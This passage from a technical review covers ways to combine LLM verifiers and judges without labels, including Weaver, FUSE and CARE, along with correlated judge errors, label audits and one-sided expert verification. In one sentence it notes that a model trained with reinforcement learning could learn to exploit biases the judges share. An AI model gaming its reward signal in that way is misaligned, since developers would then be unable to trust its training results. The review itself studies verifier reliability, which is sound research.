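- If more than 80% are correct, it drops those that accept fewer than 20%.

Discarding some verifiers can change accuracy substantially. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA questions, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 52.0% accuracy with every verifier included and 72.7% after dropping those that accepted or rejected nearly every answer. On MATH-500, accuracy was 90.4% with every verifier, 93.4% after dropping only those that rejected nearly every answer, and 83.4% after dropping only those that accepted nearly every answer. The best rule for discarding verifiers therefore differs between benchmarks, and a developer can't identify it without labels.

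The 1% set is sometimes too small. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied the number of labels used to estimate p, GPQA Diamond accuracy was 67.1% with labels for 1% of questions and 72.7% with 5%. Using more than 5% brought no further gain. When they varied only the labels used to set the thresholds, 1% was enough.

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, used Weaver to check whether room layouts and posters match a description. GPT-5.4 wrote many small checking programs for each task, and a person labelled about ten layouts. Combining the programs with Weaver generally worked better than using a majority vote, a logistic regression or the best single program. But Weaver failed when it relied only on its own rule for discarding verifiers, so Zhang and colleagues first had to test each program on the labelled layouts and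 remove the poor ones.

### Weaver's results

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the table includes only its college-level science, mathematics and medicine questions. MMLU Pro is a harder version of the test.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
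|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| MMLU, college level | 82.6 | 84.1 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 |

The average is 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that an older, cheaper model with good verification can match a reasoning model.

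The last row is doubtful. Lee and colleagues ran Weaver's published code on the same data, with labels for 5% of the questions, and obtained 64.1% on GPQA Diamond and 66.4% on the full GPQA set. They say the code reveals several typos in the Weaver paper's results. The pass@1 and coverage in the last row also match their figures for the full set, not for GPQA Diamond. Their results for the other three benchmarks agree with the table. With 64.1% in the last row, Weaver's average falls to 85.7%, which is still far above a majority vote but a point below o3-mini, contrary to the paper's claim that Weaver overtook it.

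Weaver does less well when correct answers are rare. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that it had trouble selecting correct answers to a set of competition problems. For 72% of those problems, less than 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers also takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

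Weaver normally uses one pair of error rates per verifier for a whole benchmark, although verifiers do better on some questions than on others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty and fitted each group separately. Together with tuned thresholds, this raised average accuracy by 4.8 points for Llama 8B and by about one point for the 70B model. But they used the true answers to measure difficulty, so a user without labels couldn't do the same.

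Pooling easy and hard questions can also make independent verifiers look dependent. Suppose two verifiers accept every correct answer to easy questions and 60% of the correct answers to hard ones, and their mistakes on each question are independent. If half the correct answers come from each kind of question, each verifier accepts 80% of them overall. Independence across the whole pool would imply that they jointly accept 64%, but they jointly accept 68%.

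### How FUSE works

FUSE (Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling) can estimate separate error rates for each question without labels. Lee and colleagues first tested Jaffe and colleagues' method unchanged on the Weaver data. It did worse than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 combinations of model and benchmark. They attribute this to verifiers making the same mistakes. FUSE uses the same formulas but first tries to reduce the dependence between the verifiers' errors.

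**Choosing thresholds.** The formulas for the moments provide a test of independence that needs no labels. Dividing a third-order moment by a covariance cancels almost everything:

third-order moment of i, j and k / covariance of i and j = −2b × J_k

For any verifier k, this ratio should be the same for every pair i and j. If b = 0.6 and J_k = 0.4, for example, it should always be −0.48. FUSE calculates how much each verifier's ratio varies across pairs and adds up this variation over all the verifiers. It then adjusts the score threshold at which each verifier accepts an answer, one verifier at a time, to minimize the total.

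A large total proves that some verifiers are dependent, but a small one doesn't prove that they are independent. If all the verifiers responded independently to the same irrelevant property, such as a confident tone, the ratios would also be constant, and the formulas would measure how well each verifier detects that property.

FUSE then applies the formulas to the thresholded verdicts to estimate each verifier's TPR and TNR and the share of correct answers. By default, it drops verifiers whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half.

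When FUSE treats each question separately, it avoids the false dependence that comes from pooling, but it has only 50 or 100 answers per question. The estimates are weakest on hard questions. If a model is right 2% of the time, the covariance between verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 falls from 0.48 to 0.04. If each verifier has equal TPR and TNR, the standard error with 100 answers is about 0.06, which is larger than the covariance. FUSE can also pool answers across many questions, which reduces this noise but brings back the false dependence caused by unequal difficulty.

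For each group of three verifiers, FUSE uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an answer is correct, then averages these probabilities over all such groups. With 33 verifiers, there are 5,456 groups. Because each calculation combines only three verdicts, ten verifiers that each triple the odds that an answer is correct can raise those odds at most 27-fold.

FUSE uses these averages as pseudo-labels. It fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the original scores into a probability, to match the pseudo-labels as closely as possible. It then returns the answer with the highest probability. FUSE could instead pick the answer with the highest pseudo-label, but Lee and colleagues suggest that fitting the extra model smooths out errors.

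### How well FUSE selects answers

The table compares FUSE with other ways of combining the same verifiers. Here, Weaver and the logistic regression had true labels for 5% of the questions, while the plain average and FUSE had none. IMO Shortlist is a set of 123 problems modified from ones proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Benchmark and model | Pass@1 | Plain average | FUSE | Weaver | Logistic regression |
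|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 70B | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 49.9 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| MMLU Pro, Llama 70B | 69.9 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| IMO Shortlist, Qwen3 30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 53.4 |

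On GPQA Diamond with the 70B model, coverage is 75.3%, so FUSE recovers about two thirds of the possible improvement over pass@1. Its lead over Weaver is less than one question on a test of 198. Across the ten pairings of two Llama models with five benchmarks, FUSE and Weaver each scored higher in five. This evidence supports the claim that FUSE matches Weaver, which uses a few labels, but not that it is better. FUSE beat the plain average in all ten pairings. It also beat Dawid and Skene's method on the Weaver data, so the gain doesn't come merely from applying an old technique to new models.

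FUSE has a clearer advantage over Weaver when the labelled questions differ from those under test. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels from GPQA only. With answers from Llama 8B, FUSE scored 65.2%, the plain average scored 64.2%, and Weaver scored 58.4%. FUSE was only one point ahead of the average, so most of its lead over Weaver came from Weaver doing badly.

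These experiments measure how often the selected answer is correct, but they don't test the estimated error rates themselves. Selection depends only on how the method ranks the answers. If FUSE overestimated every verifier's J by a similar factor, it might still choose the same answers, but a developer who used the estimates to calculate the precision of training data would get the wrong result.

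On IMO Shortlist, estimating the verifiers' quality was no better than taking a plain average. Lee and colleagues explain that the nine verifiers were about equally good and nearly independent, so equal weights were already close to optimal. Most of the verifiers were only slightly better than chance, but averaging them raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

Combining verifiers helped much less on Humanity's Last Exam, although the seven used there included GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. An unweighted average of their scores did worse than picking an answer at random. FUSE gained 2.2 points over pass@1, or about 14 of the 649 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. GPT-5.2 alone reached 53.5%, but identifying it as the best single verifier required labels. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with at least one correct sample, so a perfect verifier would score 100%,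 and FUSE recovered less than 5% of the possible improvement. Four of the stronger verifiers, including GPT-5.2, tended to give high or low scores to the same answers even within the set of correct answers or the set of wrong ones, so their agreement was weaker evidence of accuracy than the formulas assume.

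## When label-free estimates fail, and what a few labels add

Agreement between verifiers reveals their error rates only if they make mistakes independently. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree more often than equally accurate independent verifiers would, so formulas that assume independence overestimate their accuracy.

### How shared mistakes distort the estimates

Take the three verifiers that judge 90%, 80% and 70% of answers correctly. Half of the answers are correct, and each verifier errs equally often on correct and wrong ones. With independent mistakes, the first two would both be wrong on 2% of answers, and their covariance would be 0.48. Suppose instead that the second verifier repeats three quarters of the first one's mistakes. Both are then wrong on 7.5% of answers, they agree on 85%, and their covariance is 0.70. The third verifier still errs independently, so its covariances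 stay at 0.32 and 0.24, and the first verifier's estimate becomes

J₁² = 0.70 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.933

| Verifier | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 98% |
| Second | 80% | 86% |
| Third | 70% | 67% |

The pair that errs together looks better than it is, and the independent verifier looks worse than it is. A developer who trains on the answers the first verifier accepts would expect 2% of them to be wrong, but 10% actually are.

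Combining the verdicts makes the error larger. If the first two verifiers accept an answer and the third rejects it, the estimated rates give odds of about 180 to 1 that the answer is correct, while the true odds are 4.4 to 1.

### Why more verdicts don't settle the matter

Collecting more unlabelled answers can't correct these estimates. Three independent verifiers with accuracies of about 98%, 86% and 67% would produce each of the eight possible combinations of verdicts exactly as often as the three in the example. In both cases, for example, all three verifiers accept 28% of answers. Without labels, a developer can't tell whether the first two verifiers agree because both are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

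A fourth verifier can reveal that some verifiers share mistakes, but not always which ones. Suppose it is 75% accurate and independent of the others. If all four were independent, the covariance of verifiers 1 and 2 times that of verifiers 3 and 4 would equal the covariance of verifiers 1 and 3 times that of verifiers 2 and 4. The first product is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 and the second is 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096, so some verifiers must be dependent. But the same verdicts would also arise if verifiers 1 and 2 were independent and very accurate, and verifiers 3 and 4 shared mistakes. Labels can distinguish the two cases because, in 100 labelled answers, verifier 1 would make about ten mistakes in the first case and about two in the second.

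The label-free test that Lee and colleagues use in FUSE can miss shared mistakes entirely. It checks whether the ratios of third-order moments to covariances vary, which would reveal dependence between verifiers. In the four-verifier example, correct and wrong answers are equally common and the errors are symmetrical, so every third-order moment is zero and every ratio is too. With no variation, the verifiers pass perfectly even though two of them share mistakes. FUSE also sets its thresholds to make the variation small, so low variation is weaker evidence of independence than it would be if the thresholds were fixed beforehand.

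### How often real judges err together

With human labels, researchers can measure shared mistakes directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The correlation between two judges' mistakes averaged 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

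effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their mistakes. Nine judges therefore provide about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

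Item ambiguity seems to explain only a small part of why judges err together. Kohli's prediction for independent judges already allows for higher error rates on items that divided the human annotators, and this explained only 6.8% of the gap. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes. Shared difficulty may still explain more of the gap, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. Pooling easy and hard items also makes the agreement formulas' estimates misleading, whatever the cause of the difficulty.

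Kohli found similar numbers in two other sets of sentence tasks and in a test of which of two responses is better. All of these tasks involve choosing a category or a preference rather than judging a single solution, and the nine verifiers that FUSE combined on olympiad problems were nearly independent. The figure of two votes may therefore not apply to a given set of math verifiers.

Choosing judges from different model families does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's main test, the correlation for pairs within a family differed from that for pairs across families by only 0.05, and the three most correlated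 pairs all came from different families.

### Separating quality from a shared bias

A statistical model can include shared biases explicitly. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat judges' scores as the product of an answer's true quality and hidden influences such as its length. Their method has three main steps:

1. It estimates how strongly each pair of judges remains linked after accounting for all the other judges.
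2. It splits these links into a few direct ones between particular judges and broad patterns that a hidden factor would produce.
3. It chooses one hidden factor as quality and scores the answers by it.

The third step needs information the scores don't contain. By default, the method assumes that quality affects the judges more strongly than any bias does. If this is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers, or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. But a length bias common to all judges could also affect them evenly, so only the human ratings supply the missing information.

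The researchers tested CARE on 12 benchmarks, using 11 to 20 judges with at most 14 billion parameters each. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, on ratings of chatbot responses. A plain average also did much better than the vote on those ratings, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the average's. CARE had the lowest error on all six benchmarks with numerical ratings.

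On the other six, which ask for a category or a preference, the version designed for such data beat every competing method on five. The version for continuous scores did worse than a majority vote on three. A developer who chose the wrong version could therefore lose accuracy, and would need labels to notice.

Kohli gained much less from better aggregation. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% in the main test, below the majority vote, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about two. However, the formula for effective votes describes an equal-weight average, and other weights could do better. For example, a judge that responds only to length is useless alone, but subtracting its score from the others' could remove a bias they share. Kohli also tested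 weights that account for correlations, but they were unstable, closing 21% of the gap on one dataset and doing worse than a majority vote on another. Gupta and Joshi note that neither study tested aggregation inside reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to exploit any remaining bias.

### Asking the same judge again

Repeated verdicts from one judge measure its consistency, not its accuracy. Suppose a judge always accepts 10% of wrong answers and accepts each of the other wrong answers 20% of the time. A single verdict has a false positive rate of 28%. Taking the majority of many verdicts lowers the rate to 10%, but no further. The judge gives the same verdict every time on the wrong answers it always accepts, so repeating the verdict can't reveal those errors.

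The agreement formulas fail completely if a developer treats repeated verdicts from one verifier as if they came from separate verifiers. For example, a judge might be right 70% of the time, accept half of all answers and always give the same verdict on the same answer. Three runs of this judge have covariances of 1 with each other, so the formulas estimate its accuracy at 100%.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, sampled up to 64 verdicts per solution from GPT-OSS 120B. For a fixed loss of valid solutions, the share of invalid ones it could reject rose at first with more verdicts, then levelled off.

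Training on majority answers can make a model more consistent but less accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The share of the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. In a separate test, sampling more answers per question made the labels less variable, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, a larger sample only makes that answer more likely to become the label.

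### Why an estimate goes out of date

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the answers used to make it. Verifiers catch a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes, and during training the mistakes a verifier catches disappear before the ones it misses. As a result, shared blind spots account for more of the remaining errors.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Two verifiers both always accept ten of them, and each independently accepts 10% of the other 90. Training then removes 80 of the 90 mistakes that the verifiers usually catch.

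| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| False positive rate of each verifier | 19% | 55% |
| Wrong answers that both accept | 11% | 51% |

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer removed almost half of the false positives before training, but hardly any afterwards. Fitting the agreement formulas to new verdicts would replace the outdated rates, but the verifiers now share more of their mistakes, so the new estimates could be further from the truth. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

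### How many labels an audit needs

A random sample of labelled answers measures error rates without any assumption about independence. To measure a rate r to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

For a false positive rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 384 answers, or roughly 400, all of which must be wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the developer has to label about 2,000 answers to find 400 wrong ones. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would require four times as many labels.

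A developer who only needs to know what fraction of accepted answers are correct can label a random sample of those answers. If about 90% of them are correct, about 400 labels again give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and every label contributes to the estimate because the sample contains no rejected answers.

These figures assume independent answers, but a verifier often fails on several answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight answers to the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Eight such answers carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the formula for effective votes. A sample of 400 answers from 50 questions would then count as about 85 independent answers, and the margin of error would widen from 3 points to more than 6. Sampling one answer per question avoids this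 problem.

Adding a judge's verdicts to the labelled sample can reduce the number of labels needed. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction method can reduce that number by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### Planted errors and known answers

Developers can avoid some labelling by inserting mistakes into correct solutions and counting how many the verifier finds. But a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. A correct solution to 17 × 24 adds 340 (17 × 20) and 68 (17 × 4) to get 408. If a program changes the 68 to 58 but leaves the total, the solution contains a visible contradiction, because 340 and 58 don't add up to 408. A model that miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 gets a total of 398 instead, and every later line is consistent with its mistake.

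AceMath-7B-RM's low false positive rate of 2% comes from a test of this kind. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers were synthetically corrupted, so the reward model might accept more of the mistakes that models make naturally. Planted errors can also make a verifier look too lenient if some are too minor to invalidate the solution.

Problems with known answers let a developer test a verifier on natural mistakes, but they may differ from the problems it will face in use. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers to easy questions and 30% of wrong answers to hard ones. If 80% of the wrong answers in the test come from easy questions, the measured rate is 10%. If only 20% do in actual use, the rate there is 25%. A larger test with the same mix of questions would make the 10% estimate more precise but no closer to 25%.

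The verifier may also have seen the test problems in training, or be able to solve them itself. Its success is then weak evidence of how well it checks solutions to problems it can't solve. Nie and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing fairly weak models as verifiers. Two of their three test sets consist of problems published after those models' release.

### Choosing which questions to label

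During training, true labels can correct the rewards as well as measure their errors. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which questions to label when the model's majority answers supply the other labels. They measure how much a true label would change the GRPO update with

corrective advantage gap = √(Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i under the true label, and Ãᵢ is its advantage under the majority label. Suppose five of eight answers are the same wrong number, two are correct, and one is a different wrong number. Each correct answer has an advantage of −1.29 under the majority label and +1.73 under the true label. The gap over all eight answers is 5.3. If none of the eight were correct, the gap would be 2.8, because a true label would only cancel the misleading update. If the majority were correct, the gap would be zero. Labels are therefore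 most useful when the model sometimes finds the correct answer but more often gives a particular wrong one.

In a first experiment, the researchers used the true answers to calculate the gap and corrected only wrong majority labels. Correcting the labels of the questions with the largest gaps largely prevented the collapse that majority-vote training had caused, but correcting a random selection of wrong labels did not.

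The gap is unknown until someone labels the question, so the practical method trains two small classifiers to predict which questions are worth labeling. The first identifies questions whose majority label is probably right. The second ranks the rest by their expected gap. An annotator labels the highest-ranked questions, and the training program drops the lower-ranked ones. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the DAPO problems.

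| Labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by the classifiers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 100% true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true labels to a random 20% of questions gave no clear benefit over majority answers alone. With the classifiers, the 8B model recovered most of the advantage of full labelling, and the 4B model about half.

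The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of questions, because the random run kept the majority labels for the other 80% and the classifier run discarded the doubtful ones. Training only on the true labels for the randomly chosen questions worked better than mixing them with majority labels, so much of the benefit may come from removing wrong labels. The choice of questions still seems to matter, since results also fell when Wang and colleagues kept the first classifier but picked the questions for labelling at random.

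The annotator may also label more than 20% of the distinct questions. The 20% limit applies to each batch, and training made two passes through the data, so the total could be as high as 40%.

### Verification when expert time is scarce

In open research problems, a label may require hours of an expert's work, and valid solutions are rare. Nie and colleagues propose one-sided verification for this setting. The verifier should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, and experts then review whatever passes. The average number of reviews per valid solution found is

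reviews = 1 + (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

The number of accepted candidates that experts must review per valid solution is one divided by the precision of accepted answers. If 1% of candidates are valid and the verifier keeps 95% of them, experts must review about 65 candidates to find each valid solution at a false positive rate of 62%, and about 32 at a rate of 30%.

Nie and colleagues achieved roughly this improvement by splitting verification into two tasks. A model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in successively smaller parts. It then examines each suspected error separately, 16 times, and estimates the probability that it invalidates the solution. The verifier rejects the solution if the highest probability reaches a threshold. Checking one specific objection is easier than judging an entire proof.

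The table shows the share of invalid solutions that still reach the experts when GPT-OSS 120B rejects at most 5% of valid ones. Voting means collecting 16 verdicts on the whole solution.

| Test set | Voting | Two-step method | Two-step method with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Research-level problems | 64% | 42% | 38% |

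On average across the three sets, the two-step method reduced the number of invalid solutions for review by 46%. Training the model to assess suspected errors increased the reduction to 57%. The two-step method also did better than voting when both generated the same amount of text.

These figures depend on labels, because the researchers chose each threshold using the true validity of the test solutions. A developer would have to set the threshold in advance. To be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 5% of valid solutions, the developer would need the verifier to accept all of 59 independent solutions known to be valid, and these may be scarce in an open field.

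Expert reviews of accepted solutions can't replace that test, because they miss every valid solution that the verifier rejected. If 1% of candidates are valid and the verifier performs as the two-step method did on the Putnam problems, only about one in 1,400 rejected candidates is valid. A random sample of 100 rejected candidates then has a 93% chance of containing no valid solutions. If the verifier rejects twice as many valid solutions as intended, that chance is still 87%.
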